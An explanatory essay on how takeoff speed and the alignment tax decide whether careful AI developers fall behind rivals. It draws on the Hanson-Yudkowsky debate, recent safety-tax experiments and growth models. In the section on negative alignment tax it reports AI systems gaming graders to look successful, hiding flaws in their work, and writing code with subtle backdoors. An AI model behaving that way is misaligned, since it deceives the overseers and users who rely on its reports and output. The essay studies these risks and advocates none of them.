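# Do value-aligned AI projects lose out in an intelligence explosion? How the speed of takeoff changes the answer

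## The question and the terms it uses

Suppose two companies start building advanced AI on the same day, with the same number of researchers and the same budget, computers and ideas. The only difference is that the first works 5% more slowly, because it takes care that its systems end up with good values. Which company shapes the future?

In most industries, a more careful company can fall slightly behind and survive. A car maker that spends 5% longer on its brakes, for example, may lose some sales but keep making cars. Since at least 2008, some people who think about the long-run effects of AI have suspected that AI is different, because AI can help to build better AI, and whoever leads that process might gain power over everyone else. They disagree about whether a careful AI company would fare worse if AI improved from human level to far beyond it within weeks or over many years.

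An *aligned project* is a developer that gives up some time, money or performance so that its AI systems pursue good or intended values. The *alignment tax* is the amount it gives up. The project's *rival* is a competing developer that does not accept this tax, perhaps only because it thinks the extra care is unnecessary.

"Good or intended" covers two different things. A system can be aligned with humanity at large, or only with its owners, meaning that it faithfully does what they want. This ambiguity came up in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky complained about projects that would build in their founder's politics, whether libertarian or social democratic. He wanted a more abstract target (roughly, what people would want if they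 knew more and thought longer) that altruists of different parties could share. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, saw a difficulty with obedience to owners. He argued that if owners can control a workforce of machine minds well enough to keep their wealth safe, they can also use that workforce to take control of the world.

The argument about the 5% depends on what "aligned" means. If it means loyal to the owners, nearly every developer has a selfish reason to do the alignment work, since few companies or governments want a system that ignores instructions. The rival then does much of the same work, and the gap shrinks to the extra work needed to make a system care about outsiders too. But outsiders also have less reason to want the aligned project to win. If "aligned" means aligned with humanity, outsiders have a great deal at stake, and the rival has less reason to do the same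 work.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff that AI systems drive by improving AI systems, so that progress leads to further progress. The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes that paper as its starting point. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

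Whether this would happen depends on the *returns to reinvestment*, meaning how much faster progress becomes when a developer puts existing capability back into AI research. Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities. In a "fizzle", each gain in ability leads to a smaller one, and the process dies away. In a "combustion", AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up gradually, but no single system contributes more than a small fraction of the total. In an "explosion", one system gets its returns back quickly by rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. He attributed something like the combustion view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

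### Three meanings of takeoff speed

A *fast takeoff* lasts days to months and a *slow takeoff* lasts years to decades. Some authors write "hard" and "soft" instead, and the boundaries vary by author. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a takeoff as fast only if it lasted minutes to days, and as slow only if it lasted decades or centuries. More seriously, people also use these words for things other than duration. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, defines a hard takeoff as an increase in capability that is fast, abrupt and local, but a takeoff can have one of these properties without the others.

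The simplest measure of takeoff speed is calendar time, the number of weeks or years from start to finish. It matters because legislatures, courts and safety tests do not speed up when software does. The main concern in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, is that change over so short a period leaves no room for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

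The growth curve can also vary in shape. Progress might climb steadily through every intermediate stage, or it might stay low and then leap. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes the two by whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He expects that it will. (At present a doubling takes about 25 years.) *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that growth at a constant rate can look like a sudden jump to people living through it. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, someone would publish a minor paper in the year it went from 5 to 15, and society would be upended in the year it went from 66 to 200.

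The remaining property is location, meaning whether progress happens inside one project, which keeps its improvements to itself, or across a whole economy in which firms buy, copy and leak each other's advances. Even very fast progress can be spread across an economy. Hanson has modelled an economy that runs on *emulations*, software copies of scanned human brains, and predicted that it would double in size every month to every year. That is extremely fast by any historical standard, but the growth is shared across the world economy, and no single firm pulls far ahead. Slower progress can also be concentrated in one project. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of her notes on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) points out that a large gap between the best project and the next can come from an abrupt jump or from one project growing faster than the others for a time.

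For the careful company, whether advances stay within one project may matter more than how fast takeoff is. A follower that can buy or copy the leader's discoveries is in a very different position from one that must make every discovery itself, however long the takeoff lasts. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments under his 2008 post *Singletons Rule OK*. He said he was talking about large jumps in capability confined to one place, so his disagreement with Hanson there had nothing to do with the speed of takeoff as such.

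### Two opposed intuitions

The outcome of a takeoff is a separate matter from how it unfolds. In a *unipolar* outcome one actor holds the power that shapes the future, and in a *multipolar* outcome several do. Bostrom calls the single decision-maker at the top of a unipolar world a *singleton*. A singleton need not be a tyrant or even a machine. Yudkowsky's examples included a world government with its own army, and a kind of shared operating system for the galaxy whose master password only an 80% vote of the population could unlock.

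One intuition is that a fast takeoff turns any small lead into total victory. In 2008, Yudkowsky illustrated this with brain emulations, which he called uploads, running ten thousand times as fast as a human brain, so that they do about a year of thinking in fifty minutes. One state finds a trick that makes its uploads think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. This gives them an extra half-year of thinking, in which they find another couple of improvements of the same size, and their lead keeps growing. Yudkowsky did not expect this scenario to happen, but used it to explain what keeps races stable today. When a laboratory announces a battery that is 50% better, usually little changes, because somebody still has to manufacture it at an affordable price. If progress no longer depended on factories and human researchers, a modest lead could compound even if all the competitors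 started at the same time.

In the example of the two companies, the careful one falls slightly behind at the first step, and its rival starts the next step from a better position and with better tools. Grace summarizes a similar argument by Bostrom, that a faster takeoff widens the gap between projects, and that a project that starts its takeoff just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The leader might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination.

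Yudkowsky's illustration also allowed for cases where no competitor pulls far ahead. If the competitors traded all their advances, they would stay level, and if each group got most of its research from outside, a 50% local gain would not cascade far. When a lead does snowball, the aligned project's values win if that project is the one ahead. Yudkowsky insisted that a hard takeoff is good or bad depending on the goals of the AI that goes through it.

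The other intuition is that a slow takeoff is the dangerous kind. If takeoff lasts for years, many developers go through it together and none of them wins outright. They compete for customers, investors, chips and talent, and later perhaps for land and energy. A company that spends money on good values has slightly less to reinvest each year than one that does not, so it gradually dwindles and more efficient rivals without those values take its place.

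Yudkowsky, who is better known for fearing fast takeoffs, described the far end of this process with horror. In a future of many powerful agents with no authority above them, each devotes much of its resources to defence and deterrence, and all of them race to seize the resources of space before the others can. Most end up doing little but copying themselves. He took the vocabulary from Hanson, who had written papers about "burning the cosmic commons" and about life on a hardscrabble frontier. Shulman added the link to values in the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*. He argued that if punishing those who abuse the helpless takes resources, agents that evolution has shaped purely for replication won't do it, since it would leave them fewer descendants. Another commenter doubted that evolution would have time to produce such agents, because settling the reachable universe takes rather few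 doublings, perhaps too few generations for selection to remove anyone's scruples.

This second line of thought claims that a slow takeoff makes many powerful actors more likely, and that competition among them destroys whatever costs money. The first claim may be true, but the second does not follow from it. Hanson pointed out that most conflicts in modern societies happen within systems of peace and property, where the local winners rarely harm the losers much by spending their gains.

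The two intuitions imply opposite preferences for the careful company. If speed magnifies gaps, it should want a slow takeoff, or at least one in which discoveries spread. If long competition weakens companies that give up some competitiveness for their values, it might prefer a fast takeoff, provided that it is in the lead when the takeoff starts. Both intuitions assume that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, no matter how far behind it begins, a claim Hanson included in his 2008 summary of the case for explosive growth. In the fast story this happens within days, while in the slow story it takes a long time but the competition lasts long enough for it to happen.

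### From 2008 to 2021

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to make an investor believe this. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so a small group working alone has little chance of outpacing everyone else. One historical case cannot settle what a machine researcher could do, and Yudkowsky thought this case was different because Engelbart's tools never improved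 the minds that were using them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to isolating their disagreement when Hanson objected to talk of winners taking all. He wrote that any new technology can look like a total war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. Yudkowsky answered by dividing technologies into three groups according to how steep their progress is and how easily it can be shared. With the first, nobody comes to dominate even if nobody shares. With the second, one participant pulls ahead through compound growth if everyone keeps their progress secret, but sharing keeps them level. Only in this group can believing in a total war bring one about. With the third, which has few members, progress comes in sudden jumps or is hard to share, so someone gets the option of taking over even if everyone tries to trade. He placed molecular manufacturing in the second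 group and AI in the third, as a technology that advances in sudden jumps. Hanson replied that he had not yet seen the argument for putting AI there.

Bostrom asked in 2014 whether one project would get to dictate the future. He noted that the leader in past technological races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. Christiano, in a guest comment on the chapter, published by Grace, thought the burden of proof lay with those who expect such dominance. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the edge is enormous. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else.

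By 2018 machine learning had advanced much faster than brain scanning, and Hanson's emulations seemed a less likely route to advanced AI. Christiano restated the gradualist case without relying on emulations in "Takeoff Speeds", and most later arguments about fast and slow takeoff start from his version. Many readers concluded that a gradual takeoff rules out a single winner. Kokotajlo (2019) used a historical analogy to argue against this inference in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He later added a note saying that the original argument "made a big mistake", so the essay is better evidence that the inference needs defending than that it is false.

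Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in late 2021, over several posts and some hours of online chat. Neither changed the other's mind, but their views were closer than their reputations suggest. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

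## What caring about alignment can cost a project

The careful company in the opening example works 5% more slowly than its rival. That is the simplest kind of disadvantage, but caring about alignment could also delay a system's release by months or produce a system that needs twice the computing power. Some disadvantages that are harmless in a slow takeoff may be fatal in a fast one, and others may be fatal only in a slow one.

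The blog post *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea of an alignment tax and Christiano with popularizing the term. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. In the best case, the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. In the worst case, aligning a system means losing all of its performance, so the aligned project cannot compete.

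### Four kinds of cost

A *proportional gap* slows every step by the same percentage. It arises when a project permanently diverts part of its money, researchers or computers to safety. *Compute Pricing and the AI Safety Tax* summarizes a formal model of this choice by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author. In the model, each competitor divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes.

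A *fixed delay* is a set length of calendar time, such as a three-month test before release. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, gave an example in *Distinguishing Three Alignment Taxes*. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions by collecting examples of good answers, asking people to compare the model's own answers, and training the model on their preferences. The steps had to be done in order and took about nine months. Once the company could reuse its code and data, it needed about three months to produce a fairly good model.

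A *higher running cost* lasts for as long as anyone uses the system. Leike suggested expressing lost performance this way too. Suppose an aligned model makes more mistakes than an unaligned one, but does equally well if it attempts every task twice and keeps the better answer. It then needs twice the computing power for the same work, which is a tax of 100%. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between companies' models.

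The remaining disadvantage comes from *refused actions*, which would help a project win but which it won't take. For example, it might refuse to deceive regulators, steal a competitor's code or release an untested system. Such refusals usually make no difference, but they could lose the project the whole contest if theft or deceit would decide it, so a percentage describes this disadvantage poorly. Owners whose system is loyal only to them wouldn't face it, because the system would lie for them if they asked. Where courts reliably punish theft, a company that refuses to steal gives up little.

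Milder refusals already affect products. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses, and more people adopted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer safeguards. Leike cautioned that the products also differed in other ways.

Money can offset some of these costs. Leike guessed that the alignment work on GPT-3 cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself, and that most of this expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger. A rich project can pay for this without slowing down, but it has more trouble using money to make up lost time, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

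### Which contest the project is in

Whether a disadvantage makes a project lose depends on what the competition rewards. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks at least about as well as competing systems. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives before its competitors or soon after. Most competitions reward all three, but to very different degrees.

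He illustrated the point with three imagined futures, none of which he offered as a forecast. In the one he called "FOOM", a single project's AI system reaches a level of ability at which it starts to improve very rapidly while its costs collapse, and whoever controls the system gains a decisive strategic advantage. If another project is building a system that is twice as capable and costs half as much, but takes 100 days longer to finish, that project loses because the contest is over before its system exists. The example assumes that the leader needs fewer than 100 days to get from that level of ability to dominance. If the leader needed a year, the better system would arrive in time to matter.

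In "Gradual Economic Takeover", the world economy speeds up over several decades until billions of AI agents dominate it, and no single person, group or machine holds most of the power. The future then reflects the values of the most successful AI designs, those with the best combination of performance and cost, and it hardly matters if a project arrives 100 days late.

"Final Conflict" is set in the same kind of economy, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade scheming to decide the fate of the world, mostly through propaganda, shifting alliances and cold war. Clever strategy matters more than wealth, so each faction needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares little about their cost.

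The same precaution can handicap a project slightly in one of these futures and severely in another. Kokotajlo thought AI systems trained to avoid having a large impact on the world might compete well in a gradually changing economy but would do badly as advisers to world leaders, because that job requires having an impact. He expected that teaching an AI human values would take longer to get right than other approaches, but would then add little expense and barely reduce performance. That would make it a poor choice in a race to meet a deadline and a good one in slow economic competition.

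### The hope for a moderate race

Kokotajlo drew these distinctions while considering the fear that competitors willing to cut ethical corners always beat aligned systems in the end. He answered that cutting corners helps mainly with cost and performance, and that competition needs time to drive out the things humans value. But alignment may need time too. If the contest is too short, nobody finishes the alignment work, and if it is too long, the corner-cutters may win. He tentatively hoped for a "moderate date competition" between these extremes.

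A safe middle speed exists only if alignment takes less time than the erosion of values. If careful training takes an extra six months, and competition takes thirty years to drive out the companies that do it, a wide range of speeds is safe. If alignment takes ten years of research and competition takes only five to drive those companies out, no speed is safe. A seven-year contest, for example, would end before the research was finished but after the careful companies were gone. Kokotajlo did not estimate either period.

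He also allowed that the gains from sacrificing human values might be small, in which case only extremely intense competition would be dangerous. That possibility favors the careful project but weakens the case for a middle course. If erosion is slight, the project does better the less dates matter, and it should want more time.

Kokotajlo's own Final Conflict lasts almost a decade, but performance mostly decides it. A project could finish its alignment work in time and still lose because its precautions made its systems slightly worse strategists. So a takeoff of moderate length does not guarantee the balanced contest that he hoped for. The careful project needs both enough time to finish its work and a contest that small differences in cost and performance do not decide. A slower takeoff gives it more time but may make those small differences matter more.

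### How the tax changes as AI becomes more capable

A project may be able to sustain its precautions today but not during takeoff. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the safety tax as a quantity that changes as a technology becomes more powerful. At each level of capability, the tax is the amount developers must have invested in safety to avert the danger, divided by the amount they have invested in capability. A tax of 10% means one dollar of safety work for every ten dollars of capability work.

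Some problems only need to be solved once, so the tax falls as the technology grows. For example, builders who have learned to use fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings than they first had in mind. Computer security requires never-ending work because advances in the underlying systems create new ways to attack them. Many problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals, but using them always makes communication slightly less efficient.

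Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a typical dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then settle at a lasting level. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because nothing important is left to discover about making it safe. In between, developers have to take precautions and also do the research to find out which ones work. For AI, he thinks the peak probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, which would put it in the middle of takeoff. One reason to expect this is that AI may automate capability research before safety research, since gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety.

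A company with a 5% safety burden today might therefore face a far larger one for a short time. Suppose that at the peak, each month of capability work requires ten months of safety work by a team of the same size. If the safety work can be split cleanly among many researchers or AI systems, the company can pay for ten teams and finish it in a month. If each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before, the company falls ten months behind, which could decide the contest in a fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt adds that competitors may find it harder to coordinate on a sudden peak than on a gradual one.

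Because he counts total investment, safety research that a project does early reduces how much it still has to do at the peak. But some safety work may only be possible once systems reach a certain level of capability. How much a project needs to spend on safety also depends on how much risk it accepts. When people understand a danger well, a little extra spending makes them much safer. With AI, nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a project that wants to be nearly certain of safety might have to spend many times more than one that accepts a moderate risk.

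The peak alignment tax matters most if the worry is that a fast takeoff turns a small lead into total victory, while the lasting tax matters more if the worry is that long competition wears down good values. A tax that peaked high and then fell to near zero for good would be dangerous in a race of months but almost irrelevant in a competition of centuries.

AI systems used only for alignment research can bear a much higher tax than commercial ones because they have no customers to lose. Leike calculated that if this research costs 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax raises that share to only 11%. The calculation does not hold if performance losses carry over from one generation of models to the next, because they then compound.

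### What safety training costs current models

Researchers have measured one part of the alignment tax, the performance a language model loses when it learns to refuse harmful requests. Much of the recent work concerns *reasoning models*, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Before this training, the model averaged 63.4% on three mathematics and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions in a separate test. Training on short, blunt refusals reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. Training on refusals that included longer reasoning reduced accuracy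 less, to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the delay was negligible compared with the loss of performance.

Much of this loss seems to come from the choice of training data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the refusals did harm because other models had written them, in a style unlike that of the model being trained. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite three sets of safety examples in its own words before they trained it on them. The model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests was 57.8% before any safety training.

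| Safety examples | Accuracy after training on the originals | Accuracy after training on the rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Rewriting the examples recovered much of the lost accuracy on two of the three sets, but the model still ended up 9 to 16 percentage points below its starting accuracy. Safety scores stayed within about three points of their level with the original examples.

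Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, got the loss close to zero by training models on safety and reasoning together. At each step their method calculates a direction of change *s* that improves safety and a direction *r* that improves reasoning. When the two conflict, meaning that *s · r* is negative, it replaces *s* with

*s′ = s − (s · r / |r|²) r*

This removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning, with a guarantee that holds for very small steps. Average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. A model with 671 billion parameters fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on a test of general knowledge.

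These averages leave out needless refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused about 5% of harmless questions, many of which merely sound dangerous. After safety training it refused 48%, or 22% when Sun and colleagues added training against needless refusals. The near-perfect capability score at this size appears to belong to the version that refused 48%, since the safety scores are the same. The comparison also favors the method because the safer models had received extra reasoning training that the originals had not. A rival could have spent all of that computing power on reasoning.

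Several other groups report little or no loss. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that causes almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. *SafeGRPO* (2025) reports a gain for models that process images as well as text, and attributes it to better reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to a model's initial training data to give it better starting dispositions, and reports only a "marginal effect" on general capabilities.

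The same alignment method can lower performance much more in one model than in another. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment lowered one model's score on school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5, but another's only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models did better on a test of truthfulness.

Reviewers of this research disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss, and notes that earlier attempts to remove it still left a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the studies measure different things and do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss. The newer experiments support this more cautious view. A skilled developer can probably keep the loss on standard tests to a point or two, though the model may needlessly refuse more requests.

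### Why takeoff may be different

Most of these experiments train a model to refuse requests that people can recognize as harmful. A model can learn to do this without caring about anyone's welfare, so what a developer gives up to train refusals is a poor guide to what it would give up to instill good values. Test scores also don't measure the time a developer would need to make sure that a far more capable system was safe to release.

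According to *Alignment Remains a Hard, Unsolved Problem*, people can still check what current models do by reading the record of a model's work, sometimes with AI help because there is so much of it. At some point a system will do things that humans struggle to judge. Leike expected that developers would then need AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and would have to build the infrastructure for this first. OpenAI cut the time from nine months to three by repeating a familiar procedure, which is weak evidence about how long an unfamiliar one would take.

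The tax could also fall during takeoff, if AI systems become good at safety research early enough. Cotton-Barratt describes the tax on AI as unusually dynamic, because advances in AI can change the trade-off between safety and capability. Today's measurements therefore don't put an upper or lower limit on the tax the careful company would face during takeoff.

### Does alignment pay for itself?

Some researchers think the tax can be negative, meaning that alignment work can help a project more than it hinders it. The technology company AE Studio argued for this in *The Case for a Negative Alignment Tax*. Its main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which OpenAI used on GPT-3. The technique made models less toxic and far more useful, and all the leading companies adopted it. Leike reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had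 trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

*Discovering Alignment Windfalls Reduces AI Risk* calls such methods "windfalls" and recommends looking for more of them, since companies find them easier to adopt. Rivals would adopt them too, so the careful company is at a disadvantage only from precautions that don't bring benefits soon enough for a rival to want them.

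Several commenters on AE Studio's post thought those precautions were the important ones. One objected that human feedback teaches models to avoid actions "that humans can recognize as bad". Customers notice when a program crashes, but they may not notice a hidden backdoor in one that works well. Another commenter described what a real alignment tax might look like, with an unaligned model that sometimes writes professional code with subtle backdoors and an aligned model that reliably writes novice code with none. A customer who couldn't see the backdoors might well prefer the unaligned model.

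A third comment argued that alignment work may make AI more useful on average, but the nearest safe AI that could transform the world may still be harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. The outcome of a race depends on that difference in difficulty, which can remain large even if every alignment technique in current use is profitable.

Correcting the failures that people catch can also make the rest harder to find. *The Case for Satiating Cheaply Satisfied AI Preferences* describes a hypothetical AI that sometimes hides flaws in its work. Its developers catch some of these cases and punish them in training, which selects for versions that are better at avoiding whatever the developers might catch.

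Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a less dramatic example from systems already in use. On tasks that are hard to check, these systems learn to look successful, probably because the grading in training rewards it. Attempts to train better character into them have not fixed this, even though customers would presumably pay for a system without the fault. The profit motive is therefore a weak safeguard when nobody can easily tell good work from bad.

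During takeoff, a project might be the most important user of its own AI, which would do much of the project's research. The project would soon notice if the AI wrote slow code, but it might take much longer to notice if the AI did worse work on safety than on everything else. Checking for that would take time, while the project's rival kept advancing.

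## When a small gap grows and when it stays small

How far a rival gets while an aligned project checks its systems depends on how strongly progress feeds further progress. Simple arithmetic shows this, though it leaves out nearly everything else. Suppose two projects start out equally capable and learn nothing from each other. Real projects do learn from each other, which would narrow most of the gaps below. The aligned project advances at 95% of its rival's rate, and a single number, *x*, measures each project's capability. The results illustrate how gaps behave and are not forecasts.

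### A 5% gap in calendar time

Let *t* be the time since takeoff began and *dx/dt* the speed at which a project's capability is rising. Suppose that the rival's speed depends only on how capable it already is:

*dx/dt = f(x)*

The aligned project's capability *x* grows at *dx/dt = 0.95 f(x)*, where *f* can be any function that gives the rival's rate of growth at capability *x*. The aligned project passes through the same levels as its rival but takes 1/0.95 times as long over each step, so at time *t* it has the capability the rival had at time 0.95*t*.

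Since 1/0.95 is about 1.053, the aligned project takes about 5.3% longer than its rival to reach any given level. If the rival completes its takeoff in 24 months, the aligned project takes 25.3 months, about 38 days longer. If the rival takes two months, the aligned project finishes about 3 days later. These figures hold for every rule *f*.

A *clock-time lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. By that measure, the aligned project is less far behind in a fast takeoff than in a slow one (three days rather than 38). But the leader can gain a lot of capability in three days if progress is fast enough. A *capability lead* is how much more capable the leader is than the follower at the same moment, and it depends heavily on the rule *f*.

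### Three growth laws

In Bostrom's model of takeoff, a system's rate of improvement is the effort that goes into improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, his word for how hard the next improvement is. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* examines what happens once the system does nearly all the work on itself, so that the effort is proportional to its capability. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the two cancel out, and the system improves by the same amount every month. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, so capability doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as capability rises, growth can be *hyperbolic*, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before.

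Yudkowsky's paper on the intelligence explosion gives an example of hyperbolic growth. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and the formula would reach infinite speed after 36 months in total. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that research should go substantially faster when researchers can speed up their own thinking, though he did not trust the formula as a forecast.

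The comparison of the three laws starts both projects at *x* = 1 and ends when the rival reaches 1,000. The constant *c* sets the speed of growth.

With constant additions, *dx/dt = c*, so *x = 1 + ct*. The rival reaches 1,000 when *ct* is 999. The aligned project is then at 1 + 0.95 × 999, or about 950, which is 95% of the rival's capability.

With exponential growth, *dx/dt = cx*, which gives *x = e^(ct)*. When the rival's capability reaches 1,000, the aligned project's is 1,000 to the power of 0.95, or about 708, which is 71% of its rival's.

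With hyperbolic growth, *dx/dt = cx²*, which gives *x = 1/(1 − ct)*. The rival reaches 1,000 when its *ct* is 0.999. The aligned project's *ct* is then 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.949, so its *x* is only about 19.6, which is 2% of its rival's capability.

The same 5% leads to such different results because a shortfall affects later growth differently in each case. With constant additions, falling behind doesn't slow a project's later progress. With exponential growth, a less capable project adds less each month, although both projects keep growing at steady percentage rates. With hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with capability, so a project that falls behind grows at a lower rate and falls further behind.

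Most of this damage comes late. In a 24-month hyperbolic takeoff, the rival has doubled its capability after a year, and the aligned project is at 95% of the rival's level. After about 21.6 months, the rival has grown tenfold and the aligned project is at 69%. It then falls to 2% over the next ten weeks. During the first year, the gap would look as harmless as it would under constant additions.

An unequal start has similar effects. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks what happens to two economies of different sizes that obey the same growth law. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow exponentially at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. If they grow hyperbolically without trading or sharing technology, each economy's output *Y* follows

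*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is the output it starts with and *k* sets the pace. The larger economy has a larger *Y₀* and therefore grows faster. By the moment at which the formula gives it infinite output, an economy one-eighth its size has grown by only 14%.

### Returns between the three laws

Nothing limits real progress to these three laws. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a mathematical study of intelligence explosions, starts from an equation that includes all of them:

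*dx/dt = cx^α*

The exponent *α* measures the returns to reinvestment. It is 0 for constant additions, 1 for exponential growth and 2 for the hyperbolic case above. If *α* is greater than 1, growth reaches infinity in finite time. When the rival has grown 1,000-fold, an aligned project that is 5% slower has 91% of its rival's capability if *α* is 0.5, about 50% if it is 1.2, and 16% if it is 1.5. If improvement becomes harder so quickly that *α* is negative, the gap ends up smaller than the original 5%. With *α* at −1, the aligned project has 97% of its rival's capability.

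*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) surveys such models and concludes that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. But they do not necessarily produce a radical gap. With *α* at 1.1, the aligned project still has 62% of its rival's capability after the rival has grown 1,000-fold, compared with 71% under exponential growth. By the time the rival's formula reaches infinity, the aligned project has grown about ten trillion-fold if *α* is 1.1, but only 20-fold if *α* is 2. Both formulas contain a singularity, but with *α* at 1.1 some physical limit would almost certainly stop the rival long before the gap became overwhelming.

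Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. A simple version is *dx/dt = cx(1 + ln x)*, where *ln* is the natural logarithm. It leaves the aligned project at 46%.

The exponent combines several effects. Ord explains how recent models of AI research adapt an equation by the economist Charles Jones, with *x* now standing for how efficiently AI software uses computing power. The amount of AI research labor is then *Cx*, where *C* is the quantity of computing power, and

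*dx/dt = c(Cx)^λ x^φ*

The exponent *λ* (lambda) is less than 1 if researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The exponent *φ* (phi) describes whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. With *C* fixed, capability on the right-hand side is raised to the power *λ + φ*, which takes the place of *α*. If *λ* is 0.7 and *φ* is 0, the aligned project finishes at 86% of its rival's capability. If *φ* is 0.5 instead, it finishes at 50%. These values are only examples, and people disagree about which values are realistic.

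This equation also shows that an aligned project can divert 5% of its computing power to safety work without slowing by 5%. If *λ* is 0.7, its progress slows by only about 3.5%, because the researchers it gives up were partly duplicating the work of others. If *α* is also 1.2, it finishes at 61% of its rival's capability instead of 50%.

The gap can be larger if aligned systems need more computing power to run. If they need 10% more for every task, a project gets only 91% as much work as its rival from the same computers. If its progress slows in proportion, then under exponential growth it will be at 53% of the rival's level when the rival has grown 1,000-fold. If its systems need twice the computing power, it will be at 3%. A smaller slowdown narrows the gap under both exponential and hyperbolic growth. A project that is only 1% slower ends at 93% of the rival's level under exponential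 growth and 9% under hyperbolic growth.

### Why the length of takeoff drops out

These percentages are the same whether takeoff lasts two months or 24, because changing the constant *c* changes the speed of both projects equally.

The first nuclear reactor shows the difference between the return on each step and the time each step takes. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago assembled a pile of uranium and graphite in which each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones. The neutron count doubled only every two minutes, because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late and slowed the reaction. Yudkowsky points out that if the pile had reached 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Ten doublings would then have taken one second instead of 20 minutes. At either speed, a second pile growing 5% more slowly would have 71% as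 many neutrons as the first after the first had doubled ten times.

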